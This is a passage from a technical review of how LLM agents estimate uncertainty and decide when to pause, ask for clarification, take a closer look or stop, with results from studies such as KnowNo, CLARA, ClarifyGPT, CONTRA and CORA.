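Raising the temperature made little difference to the choice of button. When the text was random enough to affect the choice, the model could no longer write valid actions. In one run that Rahn and colleagues examined closely, the model's reasoning affected its choice at the fourth step, but by the 17th it chose the same button whatever reasoning it wrote first. By then, the prompt contained a long record of the agent's own choices. Agreement late in a run may therefore reflect the agent's tendency to repeat its earlier choices rather than additional evidence that the action is right.

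This is a consistent error in actions, but it comes from an old model doing a very simple task. Rahn and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had narrowed the choices. The studies of post-training described here didn't measure agents' actions. Researchers could make a direct comparison with Olmo 3 by giving the same saved prompts to the copies from each training stage and counting the distinct actions. But the model from before post-training might often fail to write a valid tool call, and counting those failures as distinct actions would exaggerate how much variety post-training removed.

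### Asking a second model

Adding a second model captures disagreement between models, a part of uncertainty that samples from one model always miss. Tan and colleagues found that this disagreement could expose many consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The remaining questions include some that Llama also got wrong, but in a different way or less consistently. Llama is also five times larger, so some of the difference probably comes from its greater knowledge.

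They used this to improve their probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another small network estimates the risk of error from the second model's activations. The final score is

(1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second,

with λ chosen on separate validation data. On consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training and test questions came from different sets. The second model has to process the answer only once, which is much cheaper than sampling ten answers from it.

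Most of the benefit may come from using a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but Llama alone reached 0.874. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached only 0.813 alone, slightly below the original probe, but combining the two gave 0.845. So a different model can help even if it isn't better, though this comparison covers only one model's answers to one set of questions. The larger Llama's result is also useful to operators of closed models, because they could probe an open second model without access to the first one's activations.

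A second model also raises false alarms. Suppose an agent's drafts agree on the right action at 90 steps and on a wrong one at 10. If the second model flags nine of the ten wrong actions and 20 of the 90 right ones, more than two-thirds of its flags are mistaken.

Different models can also make the same mistake, as Rhodes found with a panel of four models from three companies. The models classified each condition in a rule as one that a fixed check could settle or one that needed judgment. On text from financial regulation and the EU's AI Act, all four called 33 conditions checkable, and 97% of those labels were right. The models were biased in opposite directions on that text, so they rarely all made the same error. On the credit agent's own rules, all four were biased in the same direction. They agreed that 41 conditions were checkable and were wrong about seven, so 83% of those labels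 were right. Calling every condition checkable would have been right 67% of the time.

One of those rules forbids the agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field, so a check that reads it would only show what the agent recorded, even though the rule looks like a simple lookup. Rhodes later added a fifth model, trained to reason at length before answering, and it agreed with the other four on all 41 conditions, including the seven errors. The number of errors depends on the labels, because Rhodes counted 20 conditions that involve both a check and judgment as needing judgment. If those 20 were counted as checkable, at most four of the seven would still be errors.

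### Rewording the prompt and varying the context

Rewording a prompt takes fewer resources than adding a model, and it can expose instability that repeating the same prompt misses. GPT-4o gave the same label 97% of the time when Rhodes repeated the classification months later with identical prompts at temperature 0. But when Rhodes put neutral phrases around the conditions on which the four models disagreed, GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of them and Claude Opus on 33%.

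However, the effect depended on the model and the kind of rewording. Llama hardly changed its labels, and Claude Sonnet changed them when another model paraphrased the condition but not when the researchers added fixed phrases. For conditions on which the four models clearly agreed, GPT-4o changed only 7% of its labels and Opus 5%. Rewording may therefore help little where all the models share a mistake, which is where it would be most useful.

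Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *DiverseAgentEntropy*, compared rewording with a broader change of context on five sets of factual questions. They tried four ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer:

- asking the same question five times
- asking five questions with the same meaning
- asking five different questions that all depend on the same fact
- giving each copy of the model a different question, then letting the copies compare their answers

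| Method | Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy | Declined | Llama 3 70B, accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 82.3% | 12.9% | 79.4% | 3.5% |
| Reworded questions | 81.5% | 14.9% | 81.8% | 8.4% |
| Different questions | 85.8% | 34.2% | 81.1% | 12.1% |
| Different questions, then comparison | 88.3% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 8.4% |

Accuracy here covers only the questions the model answered. Rewording did not help Claude. It made Llama more accurate, but Llama declined more than twice as many questions. Asking different questions improved Claude's accuracy because Claude declined about a third of the questions, including many it could have answered correctly. The extra context can also mislead a model. Even on questions where all the copies eventually agreed on the right answer, 11% to 33% of their first answers were wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions.

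The full method pairs copies that gave different answers, shows each the other's question and answer, and lets each keep or change its own answer. The final score is the entropy of the copies' answers, with less weight for copies that changed theirs often. With Llama, this method was 84.1% accurate, compared with 81.8% for rewording at the same rate of declined questions. Its AUROC over all the questions was 0.83 for Claude and 0.71 for Llama, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for semantic entropy from repeating one question. The improvement is modest for a method that needs several rounds of extra calls.

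On TruthfulQA, the full method's AUROC was only 0.62 for Claude and 0.59 for Llama, the lowest of the five datasets for both models. If a model has learned a misconception, it may repeat it however someone approaches the question. The copies can also lead each other to a wrong answer. When Feng and colleagues showed every copy all the others' answers at once, accuracy fell. In half of the 30 failures they examined for each model, the copies had followed a wrong majority. Having the copies interact in pairs reduced this, but a copy that kept giving the same plausible wrong answer still made the results worse.

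These experiments tested knowledge that a model already has, whereas an agent often lacks a fact about the system it is working on. In the disk example, a program could ask the model what else might write to `/var/cache/reports` before asking for a command. The model might then draft a command that looks inside the directory first. The agent can learn what the directory contains by listing the files, but not by rewording the prompt or giving the same prompt to a second model.

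Rhodes tried a similar remedy for the credit agent's rules, using a program to run each proposed check on sample records instead of asking another model whether the condition was checkable. The program accepted a check only if the check relied on data that the agent could not write and gave the same result when the record was reworded. This rejected five of the seven errors that the four models had shared, but it also accepted only 27% of the conditions, compared with 56% for the unanimous panel. Because the program let through another error that the panel had not accepted, 85% of its accepted conditions were right, barely more than the panel's 83%.

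## Setting the threshold for going ahead

Before an agent can use a disagreement score, someone has to decide how much disagreement should stop an action. The right threshold depends on how often actions with a given score are wrong, and on how much worse a wrong action is than a pause.

### Weighing a mistake against a pause

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong given its score, L the loss if the agent executes a wrong action, and C the cost of pausing. Going ahead has an expected loss of p × L. If pausing always removes the error, it costs C and nothing more, so the agent should pause when

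p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

Suppose a pause has a loss of 1. A mistaken read-only query wastes a little time, say a loss of 2, so a pause is worthwhile only if the probability of error is above 50%. A mistaken deletion might have a loss of 500, so a pause is worthwhile if the probability of error is above just 0.2%.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action is wrong 12% of the time when three drafts agree on it, which is roughly the error rate of GPT-5's final answers in Mehta's tests when three runs agreed. The query then has an expected loss of 0.24, less than the loss of 1 from pausing, so the agent should run it. The deletion has an expected loss of 60, so three matching drafts do not justify it.

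Drawing more drafts would not solve this, because the model would still repeat its consistent errors. Even if the true error rate were low enough, an operator would struggle to show it. To be 95% confident that unanimous deletions go wrong less than 0.2% of the time, the operator would need to see about 1,500 of them without a mistake. For losses this large, the agent should in practice pause however much the drafts agree.

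The rule assumes, as a simplification, that pausing always prevents the error. If a pause prevents only a fraction r of errors, the agent should pause when r × p × L > C. If an administrator catches half of the mistakes, for example, both thresholds double. The agent should then pause before the deletion when p is above 0.4%, and pausing before the query is never worthwhile.

Agreement changes the decision only for losses between these extremes. Mehta's results for GPT-5 with five runs per question show how narrow that range can be. The table uses the reported accuracy and coverage, assigns a loss of 1 to each pause, and ignores the cost of the runs.

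| Rule | Pauses per 100 questions | Wrong answers | Total cost, loss of 2 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0 | 19.8 | 40 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Answer if at least 3 of 5 agree | 24.7 | 12.0 | 49 | 85 | 6,010 |
| Answer if at least 4 of 5 agree | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54 | 79 | 4,120 |
| Answer if all 5 agree | 51.9 | 4.7 | 61 | 75 | 2,410 |
| Always pause | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

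Checking for agreement is the best policy only when a wrong answer is about 3 to 10 times as bad as a pause. Below that range the agent should always answer, and above it should always pause. A score that better separated right answers from wrong ones would widen the range.

### How KnowNo sets a cut-off

The expected-loss rule needs an estimate of p for each score, and the agreement share is a poor estimate of p. Conformal prediction does not need this estimate. It uses labelled past cases to set one cut-off that keeps the average error rate on new cases below a chosen level.

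Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to planning with language models. Their system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should ask a person for help. In one of their examples, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction, a description of the scene and a few worked examples, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. A program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
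2. The program asks the model which option is right and records the probability of each letter.
3. It discards every option whose probability is below the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose among the survivors. The person stops the robot if the right option is not there.

The multiple-choice format removes a bias against long plans. The probability of a whole plan is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the plan gets longer, whereas each answer letter is a single token.

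To set the cut-off, a developer collects N cases and labels the right option in each. The score of case i is

κ_i = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option).

For an allowed error rate ε, KnowNo sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets q̂ to the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂.

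With 99 labelled cases and an allowed error rate of 15%, q̂ is the 85th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model gives 0.70 to deleting the cache and 0.25 to measuring disk use, both options are above the cut-off, so the agent asks. If it gives 0.90 to deleting and 0.06 to measuring, only deleting is above the cut-off, so the agent deletes the cache.

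The method works because, when the score of a new case of the same kind is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the right option is kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the cut-off then falls, more options are kept and the robot asks more questions.

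In KnowNo, the model writes its options in a single response and the scores are token probabilities, not counts across independent drafts. Ren and colleagues also tested a baseline closer to disagreement sampling. It gave the model 20 prompts with different randomly chosen examples and scored each option by how often the model picked it. The baseline did well at looser targets, but in some scenarios the model never picked the right option, so that option scored zero. It also took 20 times as much computation.

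A developer could apply the conformal procedure to agreement shares instead of token probabilities, but consistent errors would then limit it directly. If the right action were missing from all the drafts in 15 or more of the 99 labelled cases, the 85th smallest score would be 1 and the cut-off would be zero. Every possible action would pass the cut-off, so the agent would always ask.

### Success and help rates

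Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots, mostly with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the prompt only partly revealed. In another, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

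| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still led to at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials. When the researchers replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, planning success stayed at 87% while the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

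Later systems mainly try to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies each option's probability by a feasibility score. One version of the score is zero if the option mentions an object that isn't in the scene. Another is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe. In tests with a real robot, LAP reduced the help rate by over a third compared with KnowNo at a success rate of 70%. However, Mullen and Manocha compared curves across many thresholds instead of calibrating one in advance, so their results show that the score is better but do not test whether a preset threshold would achieve its target success rate.

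*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the model examples with explanations from similar past tasks before it scores the options. The paper tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household instructions, some of them unsafe, with a success target of 85% for the conformal methods. In the direct version, the model lists the valid options itself, without a cut-off.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
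|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column, which also counts overconfident choices, matters most for an agent about to delete something. KnowNo came within half a point of its 85% target, yet it was wrong in about a third of the cases where it acted without asking. Both can be true because "success" includes every case where the robot asked and the right option was on its list. The expected-loss rule requires the error rate among actions the agent takes without asking, which KnowNo's guarantee does not bound.

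A method without a guarantee can outperform one that has it. The direct version had no guarantee but did better on every measure in the table except the overall help rate. It asked for help more often, which can be right when many instructions are ambiguous.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained the planner itself to leave fewer options above the cut-off. Its loss function adds a penalty when a wrong option remains alongside the right one. The tests used Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a grid world with six possible actions. At a 95% target, the untrained model asked for help at every step, ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM reduced it to 9.7%. The target mattered much more. CoFineLLM finished 92% of missions without asking for help at a target of 85%, but only 38% at a target of 96%.

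### What the guarantee covers

Lin and colleagues note in their survey that KnowNo's guarantee is marginal, which means it holds on average and not for each kind of task. Suppose an agent handles 90 read-only queries with a 10% error rate and 10 deletions with a 60% error rate. It makes 15 errors in 100 tasks and so meets an 85% success target. A developer who wants a guarantee for deletions has to calibrate on deletions alone, and these may be too rare to supply enough labelled cases.

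The basic guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and a target of 85%, 19 out of 20 such sets would give a true success rate between about 77% and 91%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

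New cases must also be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new version of the model, a different temperature or a server with unfamiliar programs can all break this condition. CoFineLLM met its 95% target when the researchers calibrated it on one kind of grid and tested it on another with different objects. But the new grid had only 15 cells instead of 36, so the tasks may have been easier. The result doesn't show that the guarantee would hold if the tasks became harder.

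KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the agent asks in 60% of tasks and the administrator picks the wrong option in 5% of those, the failure rate can rise by three percentage points. The guarantee does not cover execution either. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. A software agent fails in the same way if it chooses the right cache to delete but writes the wrong path.

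### Tasks with many steps

An 85% guarantee for each step is weak over a long task. If errors at different steps were independent, an agent would get every step of a ten-step task right only 20% of the time. To reach 85% for the whole task, it would need a 98.4% chance of being right at each step. The single-step argument also fails over several steps, because each action changes the situations the agent meets later, so the steps are no longer exchangeable.

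Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole tasks. They score each labelled task by the lowest probability the model assigned to the right option at any step, then set the cut-off from those scores as before. If a new task's score is above the cut-off, the robot keeps the right option at every step. The robot can apply the cut-off one step at a time without knowing what comes later.

The drawback is a lower cut-off, because one difficult step determines the score of the whole task. More options then pass it at every step, including easy ones. The guarantee also requires the new tasks to be similar in length to the labelled ones. A developer who calibrates on ten-step tasks has no guarantee for a coding agent that runs for hundreds of rounds. Labelling the right action at every step of such runs would be slow and often ambiguous.

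### Limiting harmful actions

For a phone agent that proposes taps and typing, there may be no short list of options. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, instead trained a separate model to estimate the risk of each proposed action. The agent executes the action if its risk is below a threshold and otherwise intervenes. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. Given n labelled actions and a risk budget α, the program picks the highest threshold for which

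(number of harmful actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The same formula would work with disagreement as the risk score. With a budget as strict as 0.2%, it would require at least 499 labelled actions before the agent could execute anything, even if none of those actions were harmful.

*CORA* says a 1% budget means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions. If an agent proposes 100 actions and executes 20, one of which is harmful, it is within the budget even though 5% of its executed actions were harmful. Over a task with 200 proposed actions, a 1% budget also allows the agent to execute two harmful actions on average.

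The test results are mixed. On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA handled 80% correctly by the paper's measure, compared with 44% for the unguarded agent AutoGLM. But CORA's rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.6%. If the budget here was 5%, as it was in separate tests of CORA's components, AutoGLM met it without any guard. CORA's false alarm rate was 0.4% on ordinary tasks but 19% on the harmful set.

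No calibration method can meet an error target without enough pauses. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for structured text outputs such as extracted data. If the error rate without abstaining is μ and the target is α, a method that makes no assumptions about the data must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases, when each output is simply right or wrong. A score that ranked every error as riskier than every correct output would reach this minimum. GPT-5's single runs in Mehta's tests were wrong 20.4% of the time, so reaching the 11.9% error rate of three agreeing runs would require abstaining on at least 10% of questions. Requiring three runs to agree meant abstaining on 45%. Most of those pauses were due to the weakness of the signal, not to the target.

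### Whether agreement needs calibration

Mehta compared plain agreement with a split-conformal baseline, which calibrated its threshold on 70% of the questions and applied it to the other 30%, repeated over 500 random splits. For all four models, plain agreement gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage as the baseline. Mehta concludes that agreement works as well as the baseline without needing a held-out calibration set.

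The comparison shows less than this suggests, because the baseline used the same agreement score. Both methods therefore ranked the questions in the same way, and calibration only set the threshold, so their curves were bound to be similar. The benefit of calibration is that an operator knows in advance the error rate at a given threshold. When three runs had to agree, the error rate for Gemini 3 Pro was more than twice that for GPT-5. An operator who adopted that rule without labelled cases could not have known which rate to expect, and would have had no value of p to compare with C / L.

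## What the agent does once it has paused

A pause prevents a mistake only if the agent uses it well. Suppose an agent's five drafts for the disk clean-up split three to two between deleting a cache and measuring disk use. The agent could list the files in the directory, ask the administrator whether it may delete anything, hand the task to someone else or stop. Each solves a different problem. Listing the files won't reveal what the administrator meant, and the administrator may not know which program writes to the directory.

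### One score for four problems

| Why the drafts differ | What helps | Example from the disk clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Look further | The prompt doesn't mention which programs use the directory |
| The request is ambiguous | Ask the user | "Free disk space" may or may not include permission to delete |
| The model lacks the skill | Hand over to a person or a stronger model | A database fills the disk, and the model doesn't know how to shrink it |
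| No option is safe | Stop and report | Every large directory holds data without a backup |

A three-to-two split gets the same spread score in all four rows, and drawing more drafts would only measure the split more precisely.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, raises the same problem for confidence scores. A shopping agent may report low confidence because many similar products fit the request, or because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size or colour. It should proceed carefully in the first case and ask in the second. Matsnev therefore has the model state two numbers at each step:

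- **Request uncertainty** is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
- **Action confidence** is the model's estimate that its chosen action will bring the task closer to completion.

The model writes a request uncertainty score before it chooses an action. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

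Matsnev tested this with five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the instructions lacked a detail, such as "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarifying questions that were needed) and recall (the share of incomplete instructions that it asked about). On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.39 with a single confidence score, 0.50 when the model was also given its earlier scores, and 0.68 with the two separate numbers. On WebShop, the figures were 0.18, 0.21 and 0.46.

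These are large improvements over a single score, but the absolute results are modest. An agent that asked on every task would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Using the two numbers, the agents made the right decision about whether to ask on 68% of ALFWorld tasks and 49% of WebShop tasks, which is no better than chance for WebShop.

The extra instructions also lowered average task success over five benchmarks, from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev found that the model often devoted much of its reasoning to whether the request was complete and little to the task.

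The model reports both numbers itself. Matsnev rejected sampling several responses at every step as too slow and expensive. An agent could still combine the two approaches by pausing when its drafts disagree and having the model assess the request only then. The extra instructions would affect only a few steps.

### Taking a closer look

Missing facts are often the cheapest problem to fix, because the agent can look for them without interrupting anyone. The robot system of Cui and colleagues does this with its camera. The model normally sees a version of the image reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, in which the point where the gripper has to touch an object may cover very little area. Each time the robot plans its next movements, the system works as follows:

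1. The model drafts several short sequences of movements from the same image.
2. If their spread is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the average of the drafts.
3. Otherwise, a program traces which part of the image most influenced the drafts and cuts that region out of the original picture.
4. The model processes the enlarged region and generates new movements from both views.

Averaging is reasonable in the second step only because the drafts are close together. The average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right would run straight into it.

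Cui and colleagues chose the threshold based on how well disagreement predicted the reduction in error from a closer look, rather than the probability of failure. A closer look that wouldn't improve the movement is of no use to the robot, even when the movement is likely to be wrong.

The robot took a closer look at about 30% of planning steps, and the researchers estimate that the whole system needs 1.4 to 1.6 times the computation of the original model. They attribute most of the increase to detecting disagreement, which requires drawing four drafts instead of one and adds 30% to 45%. The closer looks add 9% to 12%.

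On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 94.2% to 98.4%. But the researchers had also added register tokens to the image encoder. These are extra slots that store general information so that the rest of the encoder can represent local detail. Register tokens alone raised success to 97.2%, so the closer looks added only about 1.2 points.

The paper also reports an increase from 46.5% to 69.0% on a physical robot. However, the original model's results on the ten individual tasks average 41.5%, not 46.5%. Adding register tokens alone raised the average to 54.0%, so roughly half the improvement came from a change unrelated to disagreement. The main comparisons don't include taking closer looks at every step or at random steps, so they can't show how well disagreement works for deciding when to look.

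The robot also has to look in the right place. In a simulated task of opening and closing drawers, the cabinet filled most of the image, so most of the enlarged regions looked nearly the same as before, and success rose only from 56.0% to 57.5%.

A software agent can gather more information by running a read-only command, adding the output to its prompt and drafting again. In the disk clean-up, the drafts disagree about whether to delete a directory, so the agent should find out what is in it and which programs write to it. Running `df` would add little because the agent already knows that the disk is nearly full.

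### CLARA: asking when plans differ

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that uses differences between plans to decide when a robot should ask a question. The system classifies each command as clear, ambiguous or infeasible.

CLARA first draws 15 plans. Each comes from a different prompt, with a random selection of worked examples and the objects listed in a new order. These changes should not matter if the command is clear. But if someone says "pick a block" when the table holds a red, a yellow and a blue one, the model may choose different blocks in different plans. A program converts the chosen objects into embeddings and averages the distances between all pairs to get a score. For three plans with distances of 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, the score is about 2.2.

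CLARA sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for known clear commands, so about one clear command in five counts as uncertain. For each uncertain command, CLARA uses a separate model call to check whether the robot can carry it out. If the answer is yes, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user. If it is no, CLARA treats the command as infeasible.

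Park and colleagues tested CLARA on about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the spread among sampled plans separated clear commands from the others with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.867 for the best score based on token probabilities. The full system put 71% of commands in the right category, compared with 53% when the model classified them directly. Always answering "infeasible" would have been right 37% of the time.

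Varying the prompt made a larger difference in a simulation where a robot moved blocks and bowls on a table, raising the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.864. In the same simulation, letting the robot ask one question raised its success rate on ambiguous commands by 39 percentage points. With a physical robot, CLARA classified 16 of 18 situations correctly.

CLARA can't distinguish an ambiguous command from a missing fact. Park and colleagues note that if the robot hasn't yet seen the object it needs, the plans differ and the robot asks the user a question when it should look around instead. CLARA also misses ambiguity when the plans agree. In response to "Cook something delicious for me", the cooking robot's plans were similar enough to stay below the threshold, so it began preparing bacon without asking what the user wanted.

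### ClarifyGPT: finding the question in the drafts

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used a similar idea for writing code. A request to sort a list, for example, may not specify whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system looks for such gaps by running several draft programs:

1. The model writes some test inputs, and a program creates many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
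2. The model writes several programs for the request at temperature 0.8, and the system runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If all the outputs match, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
5. The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes a final program.

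The fourth step uses the details of how the sampled programs differ, which a spread score discards. If one program sorts in ascending order and another in descending order, the user needs to say which order they want.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered these roughly 400 questions, and the share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, an increase of about 42 problems.

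An ordinary user would probably see a smaller improvement. The participants could see the unit tests the researchers used to grade the programs, so their answers may have passed on information a real user wouldn't have had. Mu and colleagues also ran larger experiments that replaced the user with a language model, which could see the unit tests too. In those experiments, average success over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8% for GPT-4 and from 58.6% to 67.2% for ChatGPT.

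GPT-Engineer, which asks about every request, solved 73.8% of the 427 problems with GPT-4, compared with 78.7% for ClarifyGPT with simulated answers. The two tools also wrote their questions differently, so ClarifyGPT's better result may not come only from choosing when to ask.

Differences between programs are an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Even when the request is clear, a bug in one draft can make its output differ and lead to an unnecessary question. The drafts can also agree on one interpretation of an ambiguous request, so the system doesn't ask about it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes tests by Richter and Papadakis in which models settled on a single interpretation, and that interpretation was wrong on 18% to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench. This is a consistent error caused by a gap in the request.

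### CONTRA: asking only if the answer matters

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, reverse this order. ClarifyGPT starts with programs that differ and looks for a question. CONTRA starts with possible questions and checks whether the answers would make the programs differ:

1. The model lists candidate questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It removes questions that don't concern what the program has to do, and those that the request already answers.
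3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. The system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. The output for an answer counts as stable on an input if at least two of its three programs agree. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers give different stable outputs on at least one input.
5. After each reply from the user, the model chooses another of the remaining questions or stops asking.

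The two-out-of-three rule prevents a bug in a single program from creating a question.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. They allowed up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of questions that covered a new missing detail on the benchmark's list, and recall is the share of listed details that the questions covered. The table gives averages over the four models.

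| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions didn't identify a new missing detail. CONTRA did better on both measures, but it still missed most of the details, and more than half its questions matched nothing new on the list. Some of those may have been reasonable questions that the benchmark's annotators hadn't thought of. The scores also don't measure whether the answers led to correct programs.

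Comparing the programs' behaviour accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed this check with GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, and F1 fell by 2.8 points. Recall rose because the check had evidently discarded some useful questions, which can happen when none of the test inputs reveals the difference between programs. F1 fell by 6.2 points when they removed the check for questions that the request already answers, and by 8.7 points when they removed the step that chooses questions after each reply.

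The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten candidate questions require 60 trial programs. But users may prefer to wait for those programs rather than answer unnecessary questions.

An agent could apply a similar test before its next action. In the disk clean-up, it could draft five commands assuming the administrator allows deletion, and five assuming the administrator wants a proposal first. If the first five all delete the cache and the second five all measure disk use, the agent should ask the administrator, because the answer would determine which command to run. If both sets split three to two, the agent would still be unsure after hearing the answer, so it needs a fact or more skill.

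The entropy decomposition used for ensembles can quantify this comparison, with the two assumed answers in place of two models. In the first case, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it between the answers. In the second, it is 0.97 bits, all of it within each answer. Matsnev cites an earlier method of this kind, input clarification ensembling, which compares a model's responses to several clarified versions of a request. Sampling can therefore separate uncertainty about the request from other causes, but only if the program varies the assumptions as well as the drafts.

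The model still has to generate the right question. In Mitsui's method, the model names a point that the request leaves open, then writes two programs that should differ only on that point. Another program looks for an input on which their results differ, and the user chooses between the two results. Mitsui tested the method on 40 tasks, each with one known gap. With each of two models, it found an input that separated the two intended readings on 92.5% of the tasks. The method also stores the user's choice as a test, so the user doesn't have to answer the same question for later versions of the program.

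### Handing over and stopping

If the drafts still differ after the agent has found the relevant facts and the user has clarified the request, the model may lack the knowledge to do the task. The agent should then hand the task over to a stronger model or a person. It can show the person one draft from each group, as KnowNo did with its surviving options, instead of only reporting uncertainty.

A model's own account of its abilities does not reliably indicate when it should hand over. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asked a cleaning robot to "organize the desk". The robot could only clean and wipe, but the model replied that it could do the task with an action called `robot.organize`, which did not exist.

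When every option could do serious harm, the only response left is to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested this with 12 models in ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the results of tool calls. Explicit instructions to quit when unsure raised safety by an average of 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for proprietary models. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Because the agents were prompted to quit, the results show that stopping can be useful, but not that disagreement among sampled plans is a good trigger for it.

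Stopping isn't always safe. If a server's disk fills up while the agent is stopped, programs on it may fail, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The best time to stop is before the first action that would be hard to reverse. An agent that stops later should report what it has already changed.

### Whether the response improves the result

Even a suitable response may come at a step where it makes no difference. *From Uncertainty to Action* measured this with 1,864 recorded runs on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, by agents built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers replayed each run up to every step except the last, gave the agent one kind of help, and let it continue to the end. They tested four kinds of help:

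- the agent's own model reflected on its goal and situation
- a critic checked the work so far in a copy of the environment
- a stronger model wrote the next action
- an adviser with notes on common failures suggested what to do

This produced about 82,000 continuations. The benefit of helping at a step is the final score with help minus the score of the original run.

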